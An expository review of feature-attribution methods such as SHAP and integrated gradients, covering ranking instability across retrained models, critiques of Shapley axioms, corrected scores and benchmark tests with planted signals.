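Caraker and colleagues looked for unstable rankings in 77 public data sets. For each, they trained 20 boosted-tree models with different seeds and examined all pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a data set as unstable if, for at least one pair, more than 10 per cent of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature mattered more. Fifty-two data sets, or 68 per cent, were unstable. The share was 35 per cent among data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent among the rest.

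They call 68 per cent a conservative lower bound, because 20 models will often fail to reveal an unstable pair. They put the chance of detecting one at 32 per cent in one passage and about 60 per cent in another. But the survey can also overstate instability. If a pair's true disagreement rate is only 5 per cent, at least 3 of 20 models will disagree with the majority about 7.5 per cent of the time. A data set with hundreds of correlated pairs has many chances to cross the threshold this way, which may explain part of the difference between small and large data sets. The survey shows that unstable pairs are common in benchmark data, but the true share could be above or below 68 per cent.

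The instability can be severe for individual pairs of features. In a data set on breast cancer, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and their order changed in 48 per cent of comparisons between models. In a simulated lending system with five correlated types of income, the main reason for refusal would depend on which of 25 models the lender used for 43 per cent of the 6,602 refused applicants.

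Even without retraining, SHAP scores can differ substantially between runs on the same model and input, because the software estimates them from random samples, as Hwang, Lee and Rosenblatt (2026) found in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. Caraker and colleagues compared the instability from sampling with the instability from retraining, using neural networks trained on the breast-cancer data. Repeating the SHAP calculation on one network made 11 per cent of the feature pairs unstable, while retraining the network made 87 per cent unstable. Using more samples reduced the instability from sampling to 4 per cent of pairs.

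### Averaging over models

In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, Caraker and colleagues found that averaging the SHAP scores of many independently trained models made rankings more stable, but using one larger model did not. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the usual practice of explaining the single best model scored 0.958, one model with about 15,000 trees scored 0.938, and averaging scored about 0.98.

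The DASH method also varies the training settings and selects models that rely on different features. On the simulated data, it did no better than averaging over random seeds alone. On the breast-cancer data, DASH scored 0.925, compared with 0.862 for seed averaging and 0.376 for the single best model.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over about 25 models. To limit the risk of ranking a pair in the wrong order to 5 per cent, the required number is

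M = 2.71 · σ²/Δ²

where Δ is the true gap between the two average scores and σ is the standard deviation of the gap from model to model. If σ is three times Δ, 25 models are enough. For perimeter and area in the breast-cancer data, σ is almost seven times Δ, so the formula requires about 120. With 25 models this pair still changed order 29.8 per cent of the time. The paper reports no changes with 50 models, but only 50 had been trained, so the averages it compared probably all contained the same models.

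If two features are perfectly interchangeable, Δ is zero and averaging over any number of models cannot rank them reliably. The gap between their averages shrinks as M grows but is still equally likely to be positive or negative, so two independent averages disagree half the time about which feature ranks higher. Averaging therefore needs a rule for declaring ties. Caraker and colleagues declare a tie when the average gap is less than 1.96 times its standard error.

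In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) illustrate why such a rule is needed. They trained five neural networks on data in which x₁ and x₂ have exactly the same role, and explained an input where the two are equal. In the averaged model, x₂ scored 4.65 and x₁ scored 3.90, which suggests a difference that does not exist. Four of the networks ranked x₂ higher, but the fifth, which had the second-lowest error, ranked x₁ higher.

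Their own rule keeps only the comparisons that hold in every sufficiently accurate model. In this example, x₁ and x₂ both rank above the other two features but are not ranked against each other. Laberge and colleagues prove that every comparison the rule keeps also holds in the averaged ranking, which orders more pairs. The rule keeps fewer comparisons when the user tolerates more error, because each comparison must then hold in a larger set of models.

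Conditional SHAP reduces the instability without retraining. When x₁ and x₂ are always equal, it gives them equal scores in both f and f′. With normally distributed features and a correlation of 0.9, the gap between the two scores at x₁ = x₂ = 1 falls from 0.2 to 0.02. The sign of the gap still depends on the model, so Caraker and colleagues are right that conditional SHAP does not escape the theorem in general. A ranking does not show how small the gap is, but a user who sees the scores can tell that it hardly matters. Caraker and colleagues' experiments do not settle how well conditional SHAP works in practice, because they used the software's "interventional" mode, which computes marginal SHAP.

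Whether averaging is appropriate depends on what the user wants to explain. A scientist who wants to know which measurements predict cancer has no reason to prefer one random seed, so an average that allows ties is the better answer. A refused borrower, however, was refused on the basis of one particular model. Suppose that model uses only salary, while an equally accurate one uses only bonus payments. The average gives both features credit, but a larger bonus would not change the borrower's result. Averaging also does not solve the problem of level and slope. Because SHAP is linear in the model, the average of the signed SHAP scores is the SHAP score of the average model, so the bound of Bilodeau and colleagues still applies.

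### Linear models escape three of the four

The theorems differ in how many models they involve and in where the conflict arises. None of them applies only near a decision boundary.

| Theorem | Models involved | Where the conflict arises |
|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and Fleuret | A class of piecewise linear models | Input and baseline in different linear regions |
| Fokkema and colleagues | One fixed model | Between inputs that need different changes |
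| Han and colleagues | One fixed model | Wherever the model departs from a straight line |
| Caraker and colleagues | At least two trained models | Features of similar importance, usually correlated |

The first three conflicts disappear if the model is a linear classifier and users can change its features freely. The weights then determine the change in output from the baseline, point every rejected applicant towards acceptance, and describe the model equally well in every neighbourhood.

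The theorem of Caraker and colleagues also applies to linear models, since f = 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ and f′ = 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ are both linear. A lender that uses a linear model can tell each applicant exactly how that model responds to a change in salary or bonus, but this advice may change when the lender retrains the model.

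## Do Shapley values measure the importance of a feature?

Users of SHAP often call a feature's score its importance and justify this with Shapley's axioms, which only one formula satisfies. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argue that a fair division of profit in a game is not automatically a measure of importance in a model. Their critique came two years before the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues and is broader, because they doubt that people can use the scores to answer the questions they ask about a model. Later critics constructed models in which SHAP ranks a feature that makes no difference to a prediction above one that does.

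### What the axioms require

Only Shapley's formula divides the full profit and also satisfies three properties. Two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares (symmetry). A player who never adds anything gets nothing (the dummy axiom). If the same people play two games, each player's share of the combined profit is the sum of their shares in the two games (additivity). Kumar and colleagues point out that dropping any one of these properties allows other divisions.

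Additivity is the hardest axiom to justify. In a textbook passage quoted by Kumar and colleagues, the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein call it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without additivity, one could split the total equally among all features that ever contribute. For the linear model f = 100x₁ + x₂, with both features one unit above average, the equal split gives each feature 50.5, while SHAP gives them 100 and 1. So additivity makes the scores sensible for additive models.

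Shapley values help much less when features interact. Suppose f = x₁·x₂, where the features are independent and average zero. SHAP then gives each feature half of the output, whatever their values. At x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1, the output is 1 and both scores are ½, although raising x₂ by 0.01 adds 0.1 to the output and raising x₁ by 0.01 adds only 0.001. Kumar and colleagues prove that SHAP also splits the output equally for a product of any number of such features. Equal shares are a defensible way to divide credit, because replacing either feature with its average of zero makes the product zero, but they don't show how the model responds to a change in either feature.

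### Two games for one model

Marginal and conditional SHAP define two different games for the same model. When features correlate, each version has a fault that the other avoids.

As in the earlier example of a copied feature, conditional SHAP can credit features that the model never uses. Merrick and Taly (2019) called this paradoxical, and Sundararajan and Najmi also objected to it. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, derives how large the effect is in a linear model. Let f = β·x₂, and let x₁ and x₂ be normally distributed with average 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The conditional scores are

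φ₁ = ½·ρ·β·x₁

φ₂ = β·x₂ − ½·ρ·β·x₁

When β = 10, ρ = 0.8 and a person has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, the model's output is 0, which is also its average output. Marginal SHAP gives both features a score of 0, but conditional SHAP gives +8 to x₁, which the model does not use, and −8 to x₂.

Conditional SHAP scores still make sense as a description of how an observer's expectation of the output changes as they learn the inputs. Someone who knows only that x₁ is high expects x₂ to be high too, and therefore expects a high output, but must revise this expectation on learning x₂. These changes depend only partly on how the program uses its inputs.

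The conditional scores also depend on which features count as players. Suppose f = x₁·x₂, where each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), each feature scores 3/8. If we add a feature x₃ that always equals x₂, no one's prediction changes, but the score of x₁ rises to 5/12, and x₂ and x₃ get 1/6 each. Kumar and colleagues derive the general formula and explain what it means for fairness audits. If x₂ is a sensitive feature and x₃ is a harmless-looking feature that always matches it, two audits of effectively the same model will produce different scores. In this example, including x₃ reduces the sensitive feature's score by more than half.

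Frye and colleagues proposed averaging only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects, so that a copy of a feature gets no credit if it is an effect of the original. This gives up symmetry and makes the scores depend on how much the analyst knows about causes. Kumar and colleagues consider this dependence a significant limitation, while Rozenfeld counts the ability to include causal knowledge among the major strengths of the Shapley framework.

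Marginal SHAP has neither problem, but it evaluates the model on inputs that cannot occur. In Rozenfeld's example, a data set records age and possession of a driving licence, and the mixtures include children with licences. Kumar and colleagues describe a data set to which an engineer has added the feature x₃ = x₁·x₂, so almost every mixture violates the equation. The model has learned nothing about such inputs, so its outputs there show only how it extrapolates. Slack and colleagues (2020) exploited this weakness by building models that discriminate illegally on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones, so that their SHAP scores make them look fair.

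### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) proposed that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values should depend on the purpose. In Rozenfeld's summary of their position, the marginal version is "true to the model" and suits explaining the model, while the conditional version is "true to the data" and suits exploring relationships in the data.

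Marginal SHAP is best suited to questions about the model itself, such as whether a credit model uses the applicant's district, because a feature the model doesn't use always scores zero.

The conditional version is better when the auditor suspects a proxy, or when the model's behaviour on impossible inputs should not count. It averages only over cases that can occur, so the trick of Slack and colleagues, which depends on impossible inputs, does not work. But an exact calculation requires a separate distribution for every group of features, more than a million for 20 features, and any shortcut adds its own assumptions. One version of TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for tree-based models, estimates conditional averages from the trees. Kumar and colleagues note that it therefore gives no credit to a feature the trees don't use, however strongly that feature correlates with one they do. An auditor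 using it to find proxies would miss such features.

An example in *MinShap* (2026) shows that whether a score is right can depend on what it is used for. A variable x₁ influences x₂, which influences x₃, which influences the outcome y, and every step adds independent noise. Anyone who knows x₃ learns nothing more about y from the other two. If x₁ and each noise term have a variance of 1, and each group of variables is scored by the variance of y that it explains, the Shapley values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6. The values for x₁ and x₂ would mislead someone choosing which measurements to keep, because x₃ alone predicts y as well as all three together. A scientist looking for a place to intervene might want to know that x₁ matters.

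Rozenfeld rejects the compromise and wants analysts to use the marginal version throughout. For two features, he shows that the conditional score is the average of two causal scores, one that assumes x₁ causes x₂ and one that assumes x₂ causes x₁. He concludes that conditional SHAP infers causation from correlation and is "fundamentally flawed". The calculation is right, but the conclusion follows only if one interprets the scores causally. Someone who learns x₁ can change what they expect x₂ to be without believing that either causes the other. Rozenfeld also treats the impossible inputs as a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation, which understates the problem if a dishonest lender can exploit them.

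### Compared with what?

Kumar and colleagues raise another objection that applies to both versions, based on research into how people explain things to each other. According to a review by Miller (2019), people ask why one thing happened instead of another that they had in mind.

SHAP scores give a contrastive explanation of why the output is f(x) rather than the average output. However, there may be no case whose output equals the average, so nobody who understands the situation would have expected it. A refused borrower is more likely to ask why the bank refused her and accepted her colleague. Merrick and Taly let the user choose the reference cases, which gives a better contrast. Even then, the effect of changing one feature from her value to her colleague's is only one of the differences that the Shapley formula averages to produce a score.

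Kumar and colleagues illustrate the danger of using Shapley values for recourse with the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a standard normal distribution. A person at x = 1 has an output of 2, and because the average output is 0, their Shapley value is also 2. The output peaks at x = 1, so any change to x would lower it. But a person who sees a large positive score and knows that their x is above average may think that raising x further would help. Bilodeau and colleagues later built their proof on the same difference between how far the output is from its average and how it changes with x.

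People also prefer necessary causes to sufficient ones, according to the philosopher Peter Lipton, whose view Miller reports. Suppose a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. When asked why a beetle with both mutations has long wings, people name the temperature, because the wings would have stayed short without it. Neither mutation was necessary, because the beetle also had the other. Kumar and colleagues consider this preference incompatible with splitting the prediction additively, but the conflict is milder than they suggest. With a baseline beetle that has none of the three conditions, SHAP gives 2/3 to the temperature and 1/6 to each mutation. This puts the temperature first, as Lipton would, but gives each mutation some credit even though removing either one alone would change nothing.

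There is evidence that many users misread such scores, though they could learn to read them correctly. Kumar and colleagues cite a study of data scientists by Kaur and colleagues (2020), in which many participants misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy.

### An irrelevant feature with the higher score

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue that Shapley values can assign more importance to irrelevant features than to relevant ones. They define relevance logically. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set.

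*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives an example small enough to work by hand. The model has two binary features, *a* is any nonzero number, and the input is (1, 1).

| x₁ | x₂ | Output | Output for a = ½ | Output for a = ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 − 6a | −2 | −½ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 + 2a | 2 | 1½ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output is 1 whenever x₁ is 1, so fixing x₁ is sufficient to determine the output, and x₂ is irrelevant. If x₁ alone changes, the output becomes 1 + 2a.

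All four combinations are equally likely, so the features are independent and the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP makes no difference. The average outputs are

v(no features) = (1 − 6a + 1 + 2a + 1 + 1)/4 = 1 − a

v(x₁) = 1

v(x₂) = (1 + 2a + 1)/2 = 1 + a

v(x₁ and x₂) = 1

and the scores are

φ₁ = ½·[1 − (1 − a)] + ½·[1 − (1 + a)] = ½a − ½a = 0

φ₂ = ½·[(1 + a) − (1 − a)] + ½·[1 − 1] = a

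Here, Shapley values assign the whole difference from the average to the irrelevant feature and nothing to the relevant one. For a = ½, the published table lists an output of −3 at (0, 0), but the formula gives −2. With −3 the scores would be 1/8 and 5/8, so the −3 is an error and the result holds for the formula.

The same can happen to several features at once. The same paper gives a decision tree with four features in which the two relevant features both score 0 and the two irrelevant ones score −0.042 and −0.208. Using a single baseline input doesn't prevent this either. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) uses a model that outputs 1 if x₁ = 1 and 2x₂ otherwise. For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the Shapley values are 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Integrated gradients gives the same two scores for the smooth function x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which has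 the same outputs as the model whenever x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1.

### How exceptional is the example?

The early examples were all classifiers with yes-or-no features, which critics could object to. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) responded in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* with examples that have other kinds of features and more than two classes. But calculating a classifier's average output still means treating class labels as numbers, and labels such as "cat" and "dog" have no meaningful average. The two-feature model avoids this objection because its outputs are ordinary numbers.

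*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* adds a version with two continuous features between −½ and 1½. When x₁ is at least ½, the model outputs x₁. Otherwise it outputs x₂ + 1 if x₂ is at least ½ and x₂ − 2 if not. At (1, 1), a small increase in x₁ raises the output by the same amount, and changing x₂ does nothing. SHAP gives 0 to x₁ and ½ to x₂. The gradient gives the right answer here, 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

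A score of exactly zero for x₁ requires a precise balance between the outputs, but a reversed ranking does not. Keep the output at 1 whenever x₁ = 1, and let the outputs at (0, 0) and (0, 1) be 1 + p and 1 + q. The calculation above then gives

φ₁ = −(p + 3q)/8

φ₂ = (q − p)/8

The irrelevant feature has the larger score in absolute value whenever p and q have opposite signs and |p| > |q|. If p and q are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, symmetric around zero, this happens a quarter of the time. The reversal therefore occurs for many values of p and q. However, trained models are not random draws, so this fraction does not estimate how often SHAP misranks features in practice.

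The ranking also depends on the population. If 90 per cent of people, rather than half, have x₂ = 1, the same person gets scores of −0.8a and 0.2a from the same model, and x₁ ranks first again. The critics' examples assume that all combinations of values are equally likely, which is rarely true of real data. Changing this assumption can remove a reversal or create one.

Létoffé and colleagues also ran the SHAP software on every possible input to six small decision trees from their earlier work. For 43 of the 112 inputs, some irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than some relevant one. The trees came from a collection of counterexamples, so the rate is weak evidence about models that people train for other reasons.

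### Dividing up a difference

A defender of SHAP could reply that none of these results is an error, because the scores are defined to divide the difference between the output and its average among the features, not to predict what would happen if a feature changed. In the two-feature model, that difference is a. If an observer learns x₁ first, the expected output rises by a, and learning x₂ adds nothing. If the observer learns x₂ first, the expected output rises by 2a, then falls by a on learning x₁. The two contributions of x₁, +a and −a, are both correct, and its score is zero because they cancel.

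This is a fair account of the formula, but people who use and recommend SHAP describe it differently. Létoffé and colleagues trace the interpretation of zero as "no contribution" to a 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who introduced this use of Shapley values before SHAP existed. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains Shapley values as allocating a surplus, but also states that they attribute relevance to features "according to how the model relies on them". In the two-feature model, the prediction relies on x₁ alone and x₁ scores zero, so anyone who defends Shapley values as the division of a difference has to give up that description.

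The critics also overstate their case by calling x₂ "irrelevant". Let a = ½ and suppose the user wants an output below 0. Changing x₁ alone raises the output from 1 to 2, and only changing both features lowers it to −2. So x₂ determines whether a change in x₁ helps or hurts this user, even though it is irrelevant under the logical definition. Relevance under that definition depends on whether the prediction changes, not on which change the user wants, so Miller's point about contrasts applies to it as well.

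*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* quotes recent work in which researchers acknowledge the criticism of SHAP but defend it by pointing to its "demonstrated effectiveness" and the more than 34,000 citations that Lundberg and Lee's paper had received by May 2025. The critics answer that popularity cannot establish rigour, and they want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. In a July conference talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) calls rigorous explanation with SHAP, LIME or anchors a myth. The critics are right that a citation count does not validate a score, but no one can refute a published finding just by constructing a model, and a reassessment would have to test each finding by some means other than SHAP.

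### A corrected score

The same critics no longer blame the Shapley value itself. Létoffé and colleagues attribute the failures to the characteristic function, which is the game theorists' name for the profit of each group, and they propose a different one:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

In the two-feature model, only groups that contain x₁ have a profit of 1, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that in general a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. An auditor who sees a corrected score of zero therefore knows that changing this feature alone never changes the prediction, which a SHAP score of zero does not guarantee.

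For recourse, the corrected score is no better than SHAP. It is never negative, so it cannot show whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the model's output. With a single feature, the score equals 1 for every model whose output is not constant. This includes models A and B from the proof of Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, even though one rises at the input and the other falls.

When outputs are numbers, someone must also choose a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as the same prediction. The scores can jump when this tolerance changes. Létoffé and colleagues use the two-feature model with a = ¼ and a tolerance of 0.5. The outputs at (0, 1) and (1, 1) differ by exactly 0.5, so under their stated rule, fixing x₂ alone also guarantees the prediction. This makes x₂ relevant, and the corrected scores are ½ and ½. With any smaller tolerance, the scores are 1 and 0,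 as intended.

Scores that carry this guarantee are also hard to compute. For some classes of models whose SHAP scores can be calculated quickly, Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the corrected scores is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known. The tool nuSHAP, which Marques-Silva and colleagues built to estimate corrected scores, therefore usually checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. They acknowledge that the result may not fully reflect the model. A feature that influences the model can score zero if no input in the sample reveals its influence.

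Marques-Silva and colleagues compared the feature rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP on 50 inputs from each of ten data sets and on 20 images of handwritten digits. They measured agreement by rank-biased overlap, which gives the most weight to the top of each list. The overlap averaged 0.84 for data on iris flowers, 0.37 for census data and 0.00 for the digits. They concluded that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools, and found it surprising that the overlap never reached 1.

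With their settings, the overlap could not have reached 1. They compare only the first five features and halve the weight at each rank, so identical rankings score 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.97. The iris data have only four features, which lowers the maximum to 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94. Both maximums appear among the highest values in their results, so the two tools agreed completely for some inputs. The larger problem is that the comparison takes nuSHAP as the standard. A low overlap shows that the two scores measure different things, but it would be just as low if nuSHAP were the misleading one.

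Work on databases supports the critics' diagnosis but suggests that their remedy is one option among many. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) studies how much each fact in a database contributes to the answer to a query, and treats the Shapley value as a family of measures, one for each choice of profit. The standard choice in that field resembles the corrected score, since it gives a group of facts a profit of 1 if the group suffices for the answer and 0 otherwise. The alternative is to count minimal sufficient sets and split the credit for each one equally among its members. For the beetle, these sets are the temperature with one mutation and the temperature with the other. The standard choice gives 2/3 to the temperature and 1/6 to each mutation, while the alternative gives 1 to the temperature and 1/2 to each mutation.

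*Shapley Revisited* finds no conceptual reason to think that either choice explains better than the other. It also proves that every score in a large family is the Shapley value of some game, though each score weights small and large sufficient sets in its own way. Being a Shapley value is therefore weak evidence that a score measures importance, whether it comes from SHAP or nuSHAP.

### Eligibility criteria in cancer trials

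A medical study shows when these objections matter. In *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI*, Liu, Rizzo and colleagues (2021) asked which rules for admitting patients to lung-cancer trials are necessary. They used the health records of 61,094 patients to emulate completed trials under different combinations of criteria, and estimated the hazard ratio for each combination. This ratio compares the death rates of treated and untreated patients and is below 1 if the treatment helps. The Shapley value of a criterion is the average change in the hazard ratio when that criterion is added to combinations of the others. Liu and colleagues concluded that many common criteria, including several based on laboratory values, had a minimal effect on the hazard ratio.

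Each eligibility criterion is a player that is either on or off, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not strictly apply, as with other yes-or-no features. The dispute over marginal and conditional SHAP does not arise either. Leaving out a criterion simply means that more patients qualify, so this use of the Shapley value is much closer to Shapley's original problem than explaining a neural network is.

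The cancellation in the two-feature example can still occur. Suppose that two criteria produce these hazard ratios:

| Criteria in force | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Only the first | 0.75 |
| Only the second | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.75 |

Adding the first criterion to an empty list raises the hazard ratio by 0.05, and adding it to a list with only the second criterion lowers the ratio by 0.05, so its Shapley value is 0. A team that reads this as "no effect" and drops only the first criterion raises the hazard ratio from 0.75 to 0.80. The second criterion has a Shapley value of 0.05, yet dropping it alone leaves the hazard ratio at 0.75. A near-zero Shapley value therefore does not show that a criterion is harmless to remove, unless the strength of interactions between criteria is limited.

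Besides computing Shapley values, Liu and colleagues directly estimated the hazard ratio for the broader set of criteria that their method selected. The number of eligible patients more than doubled on average, and the hazard ratio fell by an average of 0.05. If a cancellation had made the selected set worse, this second estimate would have shown it. A claim that a particular laboratory test has a minimal effect lacks this check if it is based only on that test's Shapley value.

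## How do attributions perform on trained models when the right answer is known?

The cancer researchers could check their Shapley values because they could also estimate the hazard ratio directly. Researchers can similarly check a trained network's attributions by changing a feature and recording how the output changes. They can also plant a signal in the training data that the network has to use, and see whether the attribution finds it. Bilodeau and colleagues used the first method and found that SHAP and IG performed close to random guessing, although the rule they describe for recourse would give the same result for a linear model. In tests with planted signals, attributions often found a signal that the researchers already knew about, but they were much less reliable at showing that a network ignored it.

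### Comparing scores with measured responses

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three of images. They took 20 test inputs and changed one feature at a time within a neighbourhood of 10 per cent of its range. They ran the networks on the changed inputs to see whether the output rose with the feature (the recourse question) and whether it moved noticeably at all (the spurious-feature question). They then tried to predict these answers from the attribution scores.

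For recourse, they predicted that the output would rise if the score was above a threshold. They tried 40 thresholds, because no single one is obviously right. A very low threshold predicts a rise in almost every case, which is right for nearly all rising outputs and wrong for nearly all others. A very high threshold almost never predicts a rise, so the reverse is true. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Random guessing produces the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, and a useful test produces a curve well above it.

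The curves for SHAP and IG lay close to the diagonal almost everywhere. The theorem did not guarantee this, because it concerns worst cases and these rates are averages over networks and inputs. Curves far above the diagonal would have shown that the theorem hardly matters for networks like these. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images.

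On their poster, Bilodeau and colleagues show results for wine-quality data and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and warn that plain accuracy can mislead when the data are unbalanced. If the output rises in 80 per cent of cases, a user who always answers "rises" is right 80 per cent of the time but stays on the diagonal.

Ten networks and 20 inputs give 200 cases for each feature. If the output rises in half of them, each rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The true error is probably larger, because all ten networks learned from the same data. So for a single feature, the experiment can rule out a large advantage over guessing but not a small one.

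### A linear model fails the recourse test

The threshold rule for recourse has a weakness even in linear models, because the sign of a score depends on both the weight and which side of the baseline the input lies on, as the earlier income example showed. With a baseline of 0, the IG score of feature j is wⱼ·xⱼ.

| Value of xⱼ | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score if wⱼ = 2 (output rises) | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
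| Score if wⱼ = −2 (output falls) | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |

Both rows contain the same four scores, so every threshold selects the same share of rising cases as of falling cases. The ROC curve is therefore exactly the diagonal, even though a linear model is the easiest case.

Marginal SHAP has the same problem, with the feature's average in place of the baseline value. If a feature is skewed, as incomes are, the rule can do worse than guessing. Suppose three people are 1 below the average and one is 3 above it. With a weight of 1, their scores are −1, −1, −1 and 3, and with a weight of −1 they are 1, 1, 1 and −3. With a threshold of 0, the rule detects a quarter of the rising cases and wrongly flags three quarters of the falling ones.

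Near-chance curves for SHAP and IG could therefore appear even if all the networks were linear, so the recourse curves alone do not show that trained networks are nonlinear in the way the proof requires. The comparison with other methods has the same flaw. The gradient of a linear model is w, so the threshold rule works perfectly for the gradient, for SmoothGrad, and for LIME when it estimates slopes. Their advantage over SHAP and IG on some tables may come from the rule.

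Bilodeau and colleagues also report better results with a baseline at each feature's minimum value, as the linear calculation predicts. The difference between xⱼ and the minimum is never negative, so the score has the same sign as the weight. The improvement suggests that many of these networks respond to a feature in roughly one direction, unlike the models in the proof.

According to Bilodeau and colleagues, every method they tested recovers linear models exactly. This is true if the user divides the score by the gap between input and baseline, but not if they compare the raw score with a threshold. The claim is consistent with the threshold rule only if the experiments corrected for the sign of that gap, in which case this objection doesn't apply. If they did not, repeating the recourse test with the divided score would show how much of the failure comes from the networks themselves. The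 theorem also covers the divided score, so the new curves would still be a fair test of the theorem's practical relevance.

The spurious-feature results are more convincing, because identifying a spurious feature requires only the size of a score, not its sign. Suppose one feature has a weight of 1, another has a weight of 3, and each can lie 1, 2 or 3 away from the baseline. The feature with the larger weight has the larger score in eight of the nine possible pairings and ties in the ninth. Linear models with such different weights would therefore produce a curve far above the diagonal, but the curves for SHAP and IG were not far above it.

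### One pixel at a time

The sign problem also explains less of the image results. Bilodeau and colleagues scaled the pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, so a baseline of zero is the lowest possible value. With that baseline, IG would have the right sign for a linear model at every pixel that is not completely black. A baseline drawn from other images would bring the problem back.

However, the image tests treat each pixel as a separate feature. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, and changing one of them by a tenth of its range hardly affects a classifier's output. Few users would ask about such a change. An auditor looking for a watermark, for example, wants to know the effect of hundreds of pixels that appear and disappear together.

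Scores that are almost useless for one pixel can still be useful for a region. Suppose each pixel's score has a 55 per cent chance of pointing in the right direction. An experiment with 200 cases could easily miss this small advantage, but if the errors were independent, a majority vote over 400 pixels would be right more than 97 per cent of the time. Errors at neighbouring pixels are probably not independent, so the real gain would be smaller. Even so, a result about individual pixels doesn't settle the question about watermarks.

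The gradient's failure on images is puzzling because the gradient should work well for small changes. Either the network's response to a pixel changes direction within a tenth of the pixel's range, or most of the responses are so small that their direction means little.

The networks were also small. The theorem applies to larger ones too, but these experiments cannot show whether training makes those networks more regular or less regular.

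### Planting a signal in images

Tests with planted signals come closer to what an auditor wants to know. An early benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), compared pairs of models and pairs of inputs for which the relative importance of the features was known in advance. Some methods were more likely than others to give high scores to unimportant features.

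Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) reported more encouraging results in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs, using images that showed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. When they removed the animals, the network still classified 97 per cent of the backgrounds as expected. They then compared each saliency map with a mask that assigned all the attribution to the background, using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. IG scored 0.70, the gradient 0.62 and SHAP 0.58.

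With a more lenient mask, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. This mask is partly circular, because it weights the background by the same method's map of the background without the animal. A high score may therefore show little more than that the method's map of the background is the same with and without the animal. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added, scored highest on the lenient mask (0.98) but only 0.075 on the strict one.

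Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) discovered a different problem with the strict mask when they trained a model on the same data in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* Their model was highly accurate on the animals alone, the backgrounds alone and both together, so a map that gives some credit to the bird may be correct.

Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by making the original images useless for predicting the labels. They took photographs of two similar bird species and replaced each label with the result of a coin toss. Then they added an artefact, such as a watermark, a blur or a change in brightness, to every image with a positive label. Only the artefact predicts the label, so a network with high accuracy must rely on it. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95 per cent accuracy.

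For these networks, nearly all the credit should go to the region where the artefact can appear. SHAP did best, but on average it placed only 69 per cent of the total score in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image, where a random map would have placed 40 per cent. Watermarks were the easiest artefact to find. SHAP's score for the watermark region grew as the network became more accurate during training and was higher for larger watermarks. The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although a network can use the absence to predict the negative class.

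The share of the total score understates how useful a map can be. An image in this test has about 50,000 pixels. Suppose a watermark covers 1,000 of them, each with a score of 0.001, and every other pixel has a score of 0.00002 in absolute value. Each watermark pixel scores 50 times higher than any other pixel, but the watermark receives only about half of the total because the other pixels are so numerous. Also, even when accuracy is high, the other pixels may still affect the network's output. They can move it between 0.90 and 0.99 without changing any decision, and a correct attribution would include that effect.

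In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept each original label with probability r, so that the bird alone allowed an accuracy of at most r. They treated the artefact and the bird as two players and the accuracy as the profit. A perfect network has an accuracy of ½ with neither player and 1 with the artefact, whether or not the bird is there. The artefact's share of the gain is therefore at least

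½ · [(1 − ½) + (1 − r)] / ½ = 1.5 − r

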